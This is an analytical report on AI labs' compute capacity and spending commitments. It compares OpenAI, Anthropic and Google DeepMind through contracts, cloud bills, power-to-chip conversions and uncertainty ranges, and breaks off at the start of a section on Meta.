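The $542–567 billion range probably includes $125–150 billion that Anthropic's November total of $895.4 billion leaves out, and omits $475 billion of cloud purchases that the total includes. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Discloses $895.4 Billion in Commitments, $16.96 Billion Q3 Revenue* (2026) reports $150–175 billion in likely payments for arrangements without a fixed price, on top of the $895.4 billion. This looks like a newer estimate of the $125–150 billion, which dates from October. Subtracting the October figure from the range leaves $417 billion, with terms of one to 20 years, which suggests leases. Adding the cloud purchases gives $892 billion, within half a percent of Anthropic's total. The match may be luck, since Kahn gets only $750 billion after including leases.

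Anthropic's own total is the best one to use, and the schedule of payments matters as much as its size. EconoTimes' *Anthropic’s $900.9 Billion Compute Commitments Stretch to 2045* (2026) gives enough dates to work out averages:

| Period | Commitments | Average per year |
|---|---|---|
| October 2026 to September 2027 | $70.7 billion | $71 billion |
| October 2027 to December 2030 | $380.9 billion | $117 billion |
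| 2031 to 2045 | $449.3 billion | $30 billion |

Anthropic's commitments for the first year are about 1.8 times its annualized bill for the third quarter of 2026. About half of the total falls after 2030. The yearly average for that period is low because Anthropic has signed fewer contracts that far ahead, and it doesn't imply that the company expects to need less compute.

The length of Anthropic's contracts depends partly on what it is paying for. Cape Fear Advisors' *Anthropic, Adding It Up* includes a twenty-year lease of 401 megawatts at a Kentucky campus, and that lease will outlast several generations of chips. The leases for Anthropic Direct, a program of data centers dedicated to the company, run for only five years. Forlini puts the rent on these leases at $125.2 billion before interest.

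Anthropic could avoid some of the payments, because about $213.8 billion of the November 2 total carries termination rights or depends on conditions that suppliers or Anthropic have yet to meet. Anthropic has fewer ways to avoid the remaining amount, roughly $680 billion, and some of those contracts require it to pay for unused capacity. Adding the arrangements without a fixed price would bring the potential total above $1 trillion.

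Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said in December 2025 that the company plans its capacity around a low-growth scenario, near the 10th percentile of what it expects. If it still plans this way, its commitments may be closer to a minimum for future spending than a forecast.

### What OpenAI expects to spend by 2030

OpenAI's best-known totals are projections. It could sign contracts for more or less than it projects, so they aren't directly comparable with Anthropic's commitments.

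In February 2026 OpenAI told investors it was targeting about $600 billion in compute spending by 2030. In July the projection reportedly rose to $750 billion (Hess, 2026, *OpenAI compute spending to reportedly rise from US$600B to US$750B*). A presentation that OpenAI prepared that month for a computing deal put the figure at about $856 billion for 2026 through 2030, according to a Financial Times report cited in *OpenAI said $600bn for compute. July's deck says $856bn* (Stan, 2026).

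At least part of the increase seems real, because the $750 billion figure is a revision of the same $600 billion projection. The further $106 billion could reflect another revision or a wider category of spending. The February target was for compute, while the presentation covered "computing power and infrastructure". Stan warns that the two may not match.

Under the largest total, OpenAI would spend $50 billion in 2026 and $806 billion over the next four years, or about $200 billion a year. The presentation also projected revenue of $350 billion in 2030, almost ten times the 2026 revenue figure. If revenue grew more slowly, OpenAI would probably have to cut its plans or find more outside money.

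OpenAI's projected cash losses for the period fell from $305 billion in May to $278 billion in July, even as projected compute spending reached $856 billion. Stan attributes this to partners financing much of the construction. A landlord that builds a data center pays for it first, and OpenAI pays rent later. The same project may therefore appear in both the landlord's capital spending and OpenAI's future compute bill, and adding the two would count it twice.

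### Why a share of spending isn't a share of compute

Dividing a lab's compute bill by the world's spending on AI infrastructure seems to greatly understate its share of computing power. OpenAI had 10 to 15 percent of the capacity in operation at the end of 2025, but its planned $50 billion bill for 2026 is only about 5 percent of the world's capital spending on AI infrastructure, which Epoch AI puts near $1 trillion a year. Axios' *AI's compute wars* (2026) gives nearly $700 billion for the hyperscalers alone, which would raise OpenAI's figure to 7 percent.

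The main problem is that rent pays for one year's use of a chip, while capital spending is the full price of a chip that will run for several years. An invented example shows how large the error can be. Suppose one lab rents every AI chip in the world, so its share is 100 percent. Each H100e costs $40,000 to install, including the building, and rents for $1.30 an hour, or about $11,400 a year.

- If the world's fleet triples from 5 million to 15 million H100e over the year, owners spend $400 billion on new chips. The average fleet is about 9.1 million, so the lab pays $104 billion in rent. Its "share" is 26 percent.
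- If the fleet stays at 15 million and owners replace a fifth of it each year, they spend $120 billion. The lab pays $171 billion, and its "share" is 142 percent.

The lab uses all the compute in both cases. The ratio mostly measures how fast the fleet is growing, and it is lowest during a boom.

Capital spending also rises before capacity does. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) put this spending at $140.6 billion in the last quarter of 2025 and $156.1 billion in the first quarter of 2026, with over $1 trillion expected for 2027. Some of the money buys buildings and power for chips that will arrive later, and some maintains existing systems, so neither portion buys compute that a lab could rent at the time.

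Comparing two labs' rental bills avoids the mismatch between rent and purchases, but it is still a poor way to estimate their relative capacity. Anthropic's bill was 42 percent of OpenAI's in 2025, but an OpenAI memo to investors put Anthropic's data center capacity at 1.4 gigawatts at the end of that year, about three-quarters of OpenAI's 1.9 gigawatts. OpenAI's estimate of its rival's capacity could be wrong. Epoch AI suggests several other explanations, which could all be true: Anthropic may have added much of its capacity late in the year, paid less for Amazon's and Google's chips, or got less computing from each megawatt. Differences in accounting could also contribute.

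Contract length also affects the price. Anthropic bought $5.0 billion of its third-quarter compute, about half of its compute bill, under short-term commitments, which it says cost "significantly more" than comparable long-term capacity. If the short-term price was 50 percent higher, that half of the bill bought only about 40 percent of the compute. Anthropic's spending rose 77 percent from the second quarter to the third, but its capacity may have risen much less. Anthropic plans to replace the short-term compute with cheaper long-term capacity, so its bill could later grow more slowly than its capacity.

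Google's costs are the hardest to compare. It pays about $5,000 per H100e for its seventh-generation TPUs, while Nvidia's Blackwell chips cost $13,000 to $17,000 per H100e. These prices exclude servers, buildings and Google's own design work, so the full difference is probably smaller. A lab that rents Nvidia chips also pays for the cloud company's profit. DeepMind could therefore have considerably more compute than OpenAI for the same spending.

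A lab's rental bill is better compared with the rent that the whole world's fleet would bring in. At $1.30 an hour, the 16 million H100e probably running at the end of 2025 would rent for about $180 billion a year. OpenAI's yearly rate of spending at that point was between the $16 billion it spent in 2025 and the $50 billion it planned to spend in 2026, or 9 to 27 percent of the total. This is consistent with Epoch AI's estimate of 10 to 15 percent, but the range is wide because OpenAI's bill roughly triples between those two years.

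## How much compute OpenAI and Anthropic rent

OpenAI has disclosed that the data centers it rents had 0.2 gigawatts (GW) of electrical power at the end of 2023, 0.6 GW a year later and an estimated 1.9 GW at the end of 2025. From these figures, Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI had 1.74 million H100e at the end of 2025, with a 90% interval of 1.25 to 2.19 million. The main evidence for Anthropic is OpenAI's estimate of 1.4 GW, which converts to about 1.19 million H100e, with an interval of 0.84 to 1.72 million.

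### From gigawatts to chips

The conversion from megawatts to H100e depends on how much computing each type of chip does per watt. An H100 or H200 draws 1,275 watts, including its share of the server around it. Networking and other equipment add about 14 percent, which brings the total to 1,453 watts. One megawatt therefore runs about 690 of these chips, each of which counts as one H100e. A GB200 needs about 2,090 watts but counts as 2.53 H100e, so a megawatt of GB200s provides about 1,210 H100e.

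OpenAI hasn't published a list of its chips. Epoch AI assumes that the capacity OpenAI added each year had the same mix of chips as Nvidia's recent sales outside China. This seems reasonable for 2025, when nearly all the chips OpenAI used were Nvidia's. OpenAI's contracts also run for several years, so it keeps using old chips as it adds new ones.

The mix of chips has to be measured by share of power, because newer chips use more power each. In an example from Epoch AI, Nvidia sells 1 million H100s at 1,500 watts each and 1 million A100s at 1,000 watts each. A lab that adds 100 MW that year gets 60 MW of H100s and 40 MW of A100s.

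A rough version of the calculation for OpenAI goes year by year:

- At the end of 2023, its 0.2 GW held about 100,000 H100e.
- In 2024 it added 0.4 GW. If these were all Hopper chips, they provided about 275,000 H100e, for a total of 375,000. Epoch AI's full model gives 384,000.
- In 2025 it added 1.3 GW, while Nvidia was switching from Hopper to Blackwell. That much power could run 0.9 million H100e of Hoppers or 1.6 million of GB200s. Epoch AI's estimate implies an increase of about 1.36 million, so roughly two-thirds of the new power probably went to Blackwells.

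Several inputs are uncertain:

| Input | Range | Effect on the 2025 estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Whether OpenAI reported IT power or building power | 90% chance of IT power; otherwise, building power is 1.1 to 1.7 times IT power | None, or a cut of 9 to 41% |
| Accuracy of OpenAI's own total | True power is 0.9 to 1.2 times the reported figure | −10% to +20% |
| Rounding | Up to 50 MW either way | Less than 3% either way |
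| Deployment lag | Half a quarter to two quarters | −17% to +16% |
| Power for networking and other equipment | 0 to 35% on top of the servers | −16% to +14% |

IT power is what the computing equipment can draw, while building power also includes cooling and other overheads. A Louisiana campus for Anthropic will draw 330 MW to provide 245 MW of usable compute, according to Parekh (2026), in *AI*. If OpenAI's 1.9 GW were building power, the same ratio would put its IT power at 1.4 GW and its compute at about 1.3 million H100e. Epoch AI thinks this is unlikely, because technology companies usually quote IT power.

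The number of Blackwells OpenAI had in 2025 depends on how long chips took to start running after Nvidia sold them. Nvidia started selling Blackwells around the end of 2024. If the lag was two quarters rather than shorter, more of OpenAI's 2025 capacity consisted of Hoppers, which do less computing per watt.

Rounding hardly affects the 2025 figure, but it makes OpenAI's earlier growth quite uncertain. The disclosed power tripled in 2024, from 0.2 to 0.6 GW. Each figure could be off by up to 0.05 GW because of rounding, so the true increase could be between 2.2-fold and 4.3-fold.

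### Checking OpenAI's estimate against its bill

OpenAI's cloud bill provides another way to estimate its compute:

H100e = yearly rate of spending ÷ (price per H100e-hour × 8,760)

There are 8,760 hours in a year. The formula uses the annual rate of spending at the end of the year, which is well above the year's total for a fast-growing company. If OpenAI's spending grew steadily from $6.8 billion in 2024 to $16.3 billion in 2025, it was paying about $24 billion a year by the end of 2025.

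Epoch AI's median estimate from this method is 1.64 million H100e, which implies a price of about $1.70 per H100e-hour. The interval runs from 1.14 to 2.41 million because both the price and the growth of spending within the year are uncertain. At $1.30, the long-term price of an H100 in August 2025, the same $24 billion would pay for 2.1 million H100e.

The two medians for 2025 differ by only 6 percent, which is probably partly luck, given how wide the intervals are. The methods also aren't fully independent, since one reason Epoch AI gives for reading OpenAI's gigawatts as IT power is that this matches the bill better.

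They agree less well for the end of 2024:

| Date | From power (H100e) | From the cloud bill (H100e) |
|---|---|---|
| End of 2024 | 384,000 (276,000 to 485,000) | 506,000 (297,000 to 773,000) |
| End of 2025 | 1.74 million (1.25 to 2.19 million) | 1.64 million (1.14 to 2.41 million) |

OpenAI may have paid more per chip in 2024 than the price used in the bill method. If its spending grew steadily, it was spending about $10 billion a year by the end of 2024, so 506,000 H100e implies a price of $2.30 an hour. At about $3, the estimate would fall to 384,000. One-year H100 rentals cost around $3 an hour in 2023 and fell to the low $2s during 2024, so older contracts could explain much of the gap.

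Timing and rounding could also explain some of the gap. If more of the growth in spending came late in 2025, OpenAI was paying less than $10 billion a year at the end of 2024. If its power was really 0.65 GW, the power estimate would rise by 8 percent. The intervals overlap, so the gap doesn't show that either method is wrong.

Epoch AI uses the power estimate. This seems right because OpenAI reported its power for the date in question, while its bill covers a whole year in which capacity and prices changed.

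In its annual report for the year to January 2026, Nvidia wrote that an "AI research and deployment company", which is how OpenAI describes itself, accounted for a "meaningful amount" of its revenue by buying cloud services from Nvidia's customers. Companies often name a customer that reaches 10 percent of revenue, but Nvidia didn't give a threshold for "meaningful". An OpenAI fleet of 1.74 million H100e would be about 13 percent of the more than 13 million that Nvidia had sold by the end of 2025, so the estimate is consistent with Nvidia's statement.

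### A rival's estimate of Anthropic

The 1.4 GW figure for Anthropic comes from the memo OpenAI sent to investors in April 2026. According to Quartz, OpenAI used the memo to argue that its compute lead over Anthropic was growing. Both companies were moving toward selling shares to the public, so OpenAI had a motive to understate its rival's capacity.

Epoch AI gives a range of 1.0 to 1.9 GW for OpenAI's computing power to allow for uncertainty. The low end also mostly accounts for the possibility that OpenAI's 1.4 GW figure measured power for whole buildings, including cooling, rather than for computing equipment alone. Epoch AI is almost certain that OpenAI had more compute than Anthropic, partly because OpenAI had raised about 50 percent more money in 2025.

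Other published figures don't narrow the range much. 22V Research (2026), an investment research firm, used Anthropic's deals to estimate about 2 GW for the beginning of 2026, but it warns that its timing could be imprecise. Measured AI, a newsletter on data center construction, also gives 1.4 GW for 2025, but it may have taken the number from OpenAI's memo.

Anthropic's fleet is harder to convert into H100e than OpenAI's because the chips are more varied. In a statement about a new supply deal, Anthropic (2026) lists Amazon's Trainium, Google's TPUs and Nvidia's GPUs. Google's TPU fleet and the Nvidia mix have similar efficiency, at about 1,010 and 945 H100e per megawatt, so Epoch AI uses the midpoint of 977 for both. Trainium2 provides only about 754. If Trainium2 accounts for 52 percent of Anthropic's power, the average is:

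0.52 × 754 + 0.48 × 977 ≈ 860 H100e per megawatt

Multiplying by 1,377 MW, the median of Epoch AI's power range, gives 1.19 million H100e.

The Trainium2 share has a modest effect on the estimate. If that share rose from 20 to 80 percent, the estimate would fall from 1.3 million to 1.11 million H100e. Total power matters much more. At the same average efficiency, 1.0 GW would mean about 0.86 million H100e, and 1.9 GW about 1.64 million.

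### Project Rainier and Anthropic's bill

Project Rainier is a group of data centers that Amazon is building to supply Anthropic with Trainium chips. The main campus, in Indiana, had about 470,000 H100e and more than 600 MW of IT power at the end of 2025. Amazon also has a data center in Mississippi with about 200,000 H100e. At least one analyst believes it runs Trainium chips for Anthropic, though other customers may use part of it. Epoch AI concludes that the two sites gave Anthropic between 500,000 and 700,000 H100e.

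The 1.19 million estimate includes about 540,000 H100e of Trainium2, which fits that range. But Epoch AI based the Trainium2 share partly on Project Rainier, so a match was likely. The other 650,000 or so would be Nvidia chips and TPUs in other data centers. Anthropic certainly rents many of these, but we can't tell how many from Project Rainier.

Amazon's own chip count gives a better check on the Trainium2 share. Amazon had deployed 1.4 million Trainium2 chips by early 2026, which would draw about 1.2 GW. If half of Anthropic's 1.4 GW was Trainium2, Anthropic used around 58 percent of those chips, which is plausible because it is by far the largest outside customer.

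Anthropic's 2025 bill was only 42 percent of OpenAI's, which is harder to reconcile with the memo. The memo put Anthropic's power at about three-quarters of OpenAI's, and converting those power figures to H100e still leaves Anthropic with 68 percent of OpenAI's compute.

An error in the reported bill probably isn't the reason. *Anthropic's IPO Filing Puts $482 Million of Capex Next to $321.4 Billion* (Global Data Center Hub, 2026) finds from Anthropic's audited accounts that compute and infrastructure cost 160 percent of revenue in 2025. With the reported revenue of $4.5 billion, that would be $7.2 billion, close to the $6.8 billion reported in the press.

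Timing explains part of the difference. Global Data Center Hub puts Anthropic's compute expense at $8.9 billion for the first half of 2026, including $5.6 billion in the second quarter. That leaves about $3.3 billion for the first quarter, or $13 billion at a yearly rate. If Anthropic's spending grew steadily through 2025, it reached a yearly rate of about $11 billion by December. So its rate at the end of 2025 was probably between $11 billion and $13 billion, or 45 to 54 percent of OpenAI's.

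Cheaper chips could explain the rest. With 1.19 million H100e, Anthropic would have been paying about $1.05 to $1.25 per H100e-hour, while OpenAI, with 1.74 million, would have been paying about $1.60 per H100e-hour. A discount of a fifth to a third is plausible for Anthropic because it uses so many Amazon and Google chips, which are cheaper than Nvidia's.

If Anthropic got no discount, its spending would have paid for only 0.8 to 0.9 million H100e, so the estimate of 1.19 million may be somewhat high. It may also be low, because OpenAI has a motive to play down a rival. The interval of 0.84 to 1.72 million allows for both possibilities.

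Epoch AI has no power figure for Anthropic at the end of 2024, so it estimates the company's compute from spending alone. Spending of about $3.6 billion a year at $1.95 per H100e-hour gives 209,000 H100e, with an interval of 145,000 to 298,000.

The two estimates imply that Anthropic's compute grew almost sixfold in 2025, and OpenAI's about 4.5-fold. Anthropic's rate of spending rose only three- to fourfold, so the price it paid per H100e-hour would have had to fall by around 40 percent. Rental prices did fall a lot, but some of the apparent growth may come from the change in estimation method between the two years.

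### Models sold through cloud companies

Microsoft has long sold OpenAI's models on its Azure cloud, and Amazon began selling them in 2026. Amazon, Google and Microsoft sell access to Claude.

The argument for counting the chips behind these services as the labs' compute is that they earn the labs money, as the labs' own inference chips do. The main argument against is that a lab may be unable to move these chips to research when it wants to train a new model. A lab also usually earns less from each of these chips than from one of its own.

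Epoch AI follows the labs' own accounting, so it counts these chips for Anthropic, which pays for them, but not for OpenAI. Anthropic books all the revenue from these chips, then pays the cloud company a share. Before 2026, OpenAI booked only its 20 percent share of Microsoft's sales, and it stopped receiving that share after the two companies renegotiated in April 2026. The case for counting Microsoft's chips as OpenAI's is therefore weaker now than in 2025.

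Epoch AI has lowered its estimate of how much compute Microsoft used for this. In May 2026 it thought that including these chips might add around 25 percent to OpenAI's total, and at most 50 percent. By September 25 percent was its high estimate, which would bring OpenAI to about 2.2 million H100e.

Anthropic's figure comes from the revenue it shares:

1. Anthropic reportedly gives cloud companies about half of its gross margin on these sales. If that margin is 40 to 80 percent, the clouds receive 20 to 40 percent of the revenue.
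2. These payments came to $360 million in 2025, which implies total sales of $0.9 billion to $1.8 billion. Epoch AI uses roughly $1 billion, or 20 to 25 percent of Anthropic's inference revenue.
3. Most of Anthropic's compute went to research and training that year, so these sales used only about 10 percent of the total.

The $1 billion figure is near the bottom of the range in the second step. At $1.8 billion, the same reasoning would give a share closer to a fifth.

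Anthropic's sales through cloud companies seem to have become more important in early 2026. OpenAI estimated that Anthropic's annualized revenue, about $30 billion, would be $8 billion lower under OpenAI's accounting rules. Epoch AI infers that OpenAI believed somewhat more than a quarter of Anthropic's revenue then came through cloud companies.

Cloud sales may still have used only a small share of Anthropic's compute. Downing (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D*, puts the cost of serving Claude's customers at less than a third of the compute bill for the first half of 2026. If cloud sales accounted for a little over a quarter of that cost, they used less than a tenth of Anthropic's compute.

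The choice has more effect on the comparison between the labs than on either total:

| Compute for cloud companies' sales | OpenAI (H100e) | Anthropic (H100e) | Anthropic as a share of OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each lab's own accounting | 1.74 million | 1.19 million | 68% |
| Excluded for both | 1.74 million | 1.07 million | 61% |
| Included for both, high estimate for OpenAI | 2.18 million | 1.19 million | 55% |

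Counting each lab's compute by that lab's own method makes Anthropic look closer to OpenAI than applying either rule to both labs does. The differences are smaller than the uncertainty about Anthropic's power, but they all make the gap look narrower.

### Capacity in 2026 and beyond

Epoch AI's estimates for the two labs end in December 2025. Most of the gigawatt figures in the news since then are for capacity that doesn't exist yet. In this table, "operating" means that the chips are running, "contract" means that the lab has signed for the capacity, and "plan" covers targets and unfinished projects:

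| Lab | Capacity | Date | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.9 GW in total | End of 2025 | Operating |
| OpenAI | 0.46 GW of AMD chips from TensorWave, a cloud company | Six-year deal | Contract |
| OpenAI | 10 GW campus in Ohio | First 0.8 GW due in 2028 | Contract |
| OpenAI | 3.2 GW campus in Georgia | Reported in July 2026 | Plan |
| OpenAI | 5.1 million H100e in New Mexico | End of 2028 | Plan, under construction |
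| OpenAI | 30 GW in total | 2030 | Plan |
| Anthropic | 1.4 GW in total | End of 2025 | Operating, by OpenAI's estimate |
| Anthropic | 200,000 more H100e at Project Rainier in Indiana | First half of 2026 | Operating |
| Anthropic | 280,000 H100e from SpaceX at Colossus 1 | Deal signed in May 2026 | Operating |
| Anthropic | About 3.5 GW of TPUs from Google and Broadcom | From 2027 | Contract |
| Anthropic | Up to 5 GW from Amazon | 1 GW targeted for 2026 | Contract |
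| Anthropic | About 15 GW in total | Coming years | Contract |

Dina (2026) reports OpenAI's AMD contract in *TensorWave OpenAI deal*, and Collins (2026) describes the company's Georgia plan in *OpenAI is spending $30 billion*. Deutscher (2026) reports the Ohio lease in *OpenAI leases 10-gigawatt AI data center campus from SoftBank’s SB Energy*. The 10 GW in the lease refers to new energy infrastructure, so the computing equipment may get less than that. Construction will continue through 2032.

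The Stargate campus in New Mexico alone would have about three times the compute that OpenAI had in all its data centers at the end of 2025, based on the projection in Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate New Mexico*.

The "up to" figure for Amazon comes from the funding announcement posted by GIC, Singapore's sovereign wealth fund. Parekh reports the 15 GW total, which includes Amazon, Google, SpaceX and more than a dozen other suppliers. This total overlaps with the individual contracts, so adding it to them would count some capacity twice.

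Anthropic is known to have added about 480,000 H100e in the first half of 2026. Together with the 2025 estimate, that makes about 1.7 million, roughly what OpenAI had six months earlier. The true total was probably higher, since this figure leaves out part of Colossus 2 and any new capacity elsewhere. Some of this capacity may be temporary, because starting in January 2027 either side can give 90 days' notice to end the first SpaceX agreement (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026, *Anthropic, Amended*).

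Anthropic's third-quarter bill of $9.9 billion gives a rough idea of its capacity by late summer. About half of the bill was for short-term compute. If the long-term half cost $1.25 per H100e-hour and the short-term half cost between $2 and $4, Anthropic had an average of 2.4 to 2.9 million H100e during the quarter, or roughly 2 to 3 GW. The prices are assumptions, and the bill may include other infrastructure, so this estimate is much less certain than the one for 2025.

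Measured AI projects that Anthropic will have 5 GW in 2026. To reach that by the end of December, Anthropic would have to roughly double its capacity in about four months. This is possible, since its bill grew 77 percent between the second and third quarters, but construction delays make it harder. *OpenAI and Anthropic scramble for smaller data centers* (Uko, 2026) reports that both labs were looking for sites of only 20 to 30 MW in September because gigawatt projects were running late. A site that size would hold 24,000 to 36,000 H100e if filled with GB200s.

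OpenAI planned to spend about three times as much on compute in 2026 as in 2025. Each dollar also buys more computing power over time, so Epoch AI expects OpenAI's capacity to more than triple, to over 5.2 million H100e by the end of 2026. Some outside forecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to have 5 to 6 GW each by then. Neither lab has disclosed a new total.

The 2025 conversion will become less reliable for OpenAI because its fleet will no longer mirror Nvidia's sales once it includes many AMD chips, Trainium chips and the custom chips it is developing with Broadcom. Anthropic has also added AMD GPUs, according to Forlini.

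Contracts signed in 2026 will mostly affect capacity in later years. Anthropic buys compute 12 to 18 months before it becomes available, according to Global Data Center Hub, which cites the filing. 22V Research reports that Broadcom expects 5 GW of demand from Anthropic in 2027 and 10 GW in 2028.

OpenAI told investors in April that it expected to reach the "low-double-digit range" of gigawatts in 2027, and that Anthropic would have 7 to 8 GW by the end of that year. Measured AI later projected 9.5 GW for Anthropic. OpenAI made its forecast before Anthropic signed with SpaceX, so new deals could explain at least some of the difference.

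## How much compute goes to the labs inside Google, Meta and SpaceX

Google, Meta and SpaceX own most of the chips their AI labs use. Outsiders know roughly how many chips each company has, but Google and Meta don't disclose how many go to the lab. Epoch AI therefore starts with the parent company's chips and works down:

lab's compute = parent's chips × share running × lab's share + compute from other sites or clouds

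| End of 2025 (H100e) | Google DeepMind | Meta Superintelligence Labs | SpaceXAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chips the parent owned | 4.98 million | 2.31 million | – |
| Share running | 69% | 74% | – |
| Chips running | 3.42 million | 1.72 million | 554,000 |
| Lab's share | 46% | 52% | 100% |
| Other sites and clouds | – | 91,000 | 61,000 |
| Lab's compute | 1.58 million | 996,000 | 635,000 |
| 90% interval | 1.01 to 2.55 million | 0.61 to 1.64 million | 587,000 to 787,000 |

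The share running allows for the deployment lag. Each figure is a median, so the steps don't multiply out exactly.

A lab's compute includes the chips that run its models in the parent company's products, such as the Gemini summaries in Google Search. It excludes chips that the parent rents to outsiders or uses to rank posts and ads. The boundary is unclear, partly because some of DeepMind's work may also support Google's older businesses. Epoch AI's *Our estimates of how much computing power is used* (2026) describes the DeepMind and Meta estimates as especially uncertain.

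### Google DeepMind

At the end of 2025, Google owned about 3.73 million H100e of its own TPUs and 1.23 million H100e of Nvidia chips. Epoch AI splits the running chips in half because Alphabet's finance chief, Anat Ashkenazi, has said that around half of the company's AI compute goes to Google Cloud.

DeepMind gets part of each half. Google Cloud rents out chips, but it also sells businesses access to Gemini, and the compute behind those services counts as DeepMind's. The internal half covers DeepMind's research and training, consumer products such as the Gemini app, and everything else Google does with AI. Epoch AI guesses that DeepMind has 35 percent of the Cloud half and 57 percent of the internal half:

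0.50 × 35% + 0.50 × 57% = 46%

If Google's compute is split evenly between Cloud and internal use, DeepMind has more than half of the total only if its share of the Cloud half is larger than the share of the internal half that goes to other uses. The medians are 35 percent for the first share and 43 percent for the second, so DeepMind has slightly less than half.

Changing one input at a time shows where the wide range comes from:

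| Input | 90% range | DeepMind's compute (H100e) |
|---|---|---|
| Chips Google owned | 4.25 to 5.85 million | 1.35 to 1.86 million |
| Share running | 55 to 88% | 1.26 to 2.02 million |
| Cloud's share | 45 to 55% | 1.61 to 1.54 million |
| DeepMind's share of the Cloud half | 20 to 61% | 1.32 to 2.02 million |
| DeepMind's share of the internal half | 40 to 81% | 1.28 to 1.98 million |
| DeepMind's overall share | 32 to 67% | 1.09 to 2.29 million |

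DeepMind's overall share, which combines the three rows above it, accounts for a little over 60 percent of the uncertainty (measured as variance in percentage terms). The deployment lag accounts for about a quarter, and the number of chips Google owns accounts for the rest. Epoch AI also assumes that if DeepMind's share of one half is higher than expected, its share of the other half probably is too. This widens the range because the two errors cancel less often.

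The lag could be shorter than in the median estimate. In a March 2026 interview published by Alphabet (2026), Ashkenazi described timing chip deliveries so that they don't wait for months in a warehouse. She was partly describing a goal, but if Google does this well, the share of chips running would be near the top of its range and DeepMind would have about 2 million H100e.

### Evidence on Google's split

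Ashkenazi first gave the figure for Cloud as a forecast. While discussing $75 billion of planned capital spending, she said about half of the AI compute would go to Cloud in 2025 (Alphabet, 2025). In Alphabet's *2025 Q4 Earnings Call* (2026), she expected "just over half" for 2026, again while explaining how the company allocates capital spending. She may therefore have meant the chips Google buys in a year rather than its whole fleet.

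A smaller Cloud share of the older chips would make little difference for 2025. About 72 percent of the compute Google had running in December had come online that year. If Cloud got half of the new chips but only 30 percent of the older ones, it would still have 44 percent of the total.

Alphabet ended up spending $91.4 billion in 2025. If all the extra money had gone to Cloud, Cloud's share of the year's spending would have been 59 percent. At that share, the estimate of DeepMind's compute would fall only to about 1.5 million H100e.

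A bigger problem is that Ashkenazi didn't specify whether she meant half of the dollars, the electrical power or the computing capacity. Google mostly uses TPUs internally, while its cloud customers can choose between TPUs and Nvidia chips. Recent TPUs cost about $5,000 per H100e, and Blackwells about $15,000. At those prices, Google's Nvidia chips would cost roughly as much as all its TPUs. If Cloud used all of the Nvidia chips and no TPUs, it would have half of the spending but a quarter of the compute. The real gap must be smaller, because Anthropic rents many TPUs through Cloud, but half of the dollars could easily mean 40 percent of the H100e.

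The evidence on DeepMind's share of the Cloud half is all indirect. Epoch AI reasons that Gemini services for businesses probably used less than 1 million H100e, because Anthropic's inference probably used less than that in total and Menlo Ventures, a venture capital firm, ranks Google third in this market, behind Anthropic and OpenAI. Cloud had around 1.7 million H100e running, so DeepMind's share was probably below 60 percent, and Epoch AI thinks it was below half.

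It may have been much lower. Alphabet reported that customers using its models directly through an API (a connection for software) were processing over 10 billion tokens, or word fragments, a minute. Google doesn't publish Gemini's size, but if each token takes 200 billion operations and the chips run at a tenth of their peak speed, this traffic would need about 170,000 H100e, compared with about 600,000 in a 35 percent share of the Cloud half. Gemini features in office software, image and video models, and spare capacity for busy hours would have to account for the difference.

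The best financial evidence for the internal half is the "Alphabet-level activities" line in Alphabet's accounts, which rose from $10.5 billion in 2024 to $16.8 billion in 2025. After subtracting head-office and other costs from that line, Epoch AI estimates that Alphabet was spending $15 billion to $20 billion a year on AI R&D by the end of 2025. OpenAI's R&D expenses for all of 2025 were $19 billion, including about $8 billion for compute.

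Google's compute is cheaper, though. SemiAnalysis estimates that a seventh-generation TPU costs 44 percent less per hour to own and run than a GB200 of similar speed, and Epoch AI puts Google's cost below $1 per H100e-hour, or about $8,700 a year. If half of the R&D money went to compute, DeepMind would have had around 1 million H100e for R&D alone. That would use up all the compute Epoch AI assigns to DeepMind, which is 57 percent of the half Google uses internally, and leave nothing for the Gemini app or Gemini in Search. If only 30 percent went to compute, R&D would need about 600,000 H100e, which fits Epoch AI's figure much better.

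SemiAnalysis also estimated that about 40 percent of all Google's compute goes to DeepMind training, which presumably includes research. This is hard to reconcile with Ashkenazi's figure, because DeepMind's training isn't part of Cloud and so would take up 80 percent of the internal half. That would leave only about 340,000 H100e for the Gemini app, which had 750 million monthly users, and for Search, YouTube and advertising. Meta, whose ad business is about as large as Google's, probably uses around 800,000 H100e to rank posts and ads.

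The two claims fit together better if Ashkenazi meant dollars. If Cloud had 40 percent of the computing capacity and DeepMind's training had another 40 percent, about 680,000 H100e would remain for other internal uses. DeepMind would then probably have more than half of Google's compute, or over 1.7 million H100e, including what serves Gemini's users. But SemiAnalysis's estimate could be too high or refer to a different date. The median of 1.58 million H100e still seems reasonable, because the research expenses and SemiAnalysis's figure suggest that it is too low, while the API traffic suggests that it is too high.

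Researchers' complaints about a shortage of chips are weaker evidence. Bloomberg's *Google’s own AI researchers jockey for access to its computing* (2026) describes Search, Cloud and DeepMind competing for TPUs. Andrew Dai, a former DeepMind researcher, told Bloomberg that a large training run in 2024 led Google to pause some research projects for about three months. Such pauses could happen even if DeepMind had most of Google's chips, because the lab puts Gemini first. Alphabet's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, has said the company makes sure DeepMind has what it needs to build leading models.

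The split can also change quickly, because Alphabet moves TPUs between internal uses as demand shifts. The Decoder reports that, according to a CNBC source, Google plans allocations years ahead but sometimes changes priorities with little notice.

Cloud may have gained chips at DeepMind's expense in 2026. Kan, Brookhart and colleagues (2026), in *Gemini is Cooked but GCP is Cooking*, argue that Cloud has won the competition for chips inside Google. They estimate that more than 20 percent of the TPUs shipped from the third quarter of 2026 to the end of 2027 will be sold directly to Anthropic. Pichai (2026), in *Q2 2026 earnings call*, reported that Cloud revenue had grown 82 percent in a year. Revenue growth doesn't show how many chips DeepMind lost, if any, since Google's fleet was growing too. Even so, applying the 2025 share of 46 percent to all the TPUs made in 2026 would probably overstate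 DeepMind's compute.

Epoch AI estimates that DeepMind had 420,000 H100e at the end of 2024, with an interval of 214,000 to 775,000. Alphabet gave no figure for Cloud that year, so Epoch AI used DeepMind's 2025 share and widened the range, which it calls a "fairly unprincipled guess". The nearly fourfold growth in DeepMind's estimated compute in 2025 therefore mostly reflects the growth of Google's fleet and isn't evidence that Google gave DeepMind a larger share.

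### Meta Superintelligence Labs

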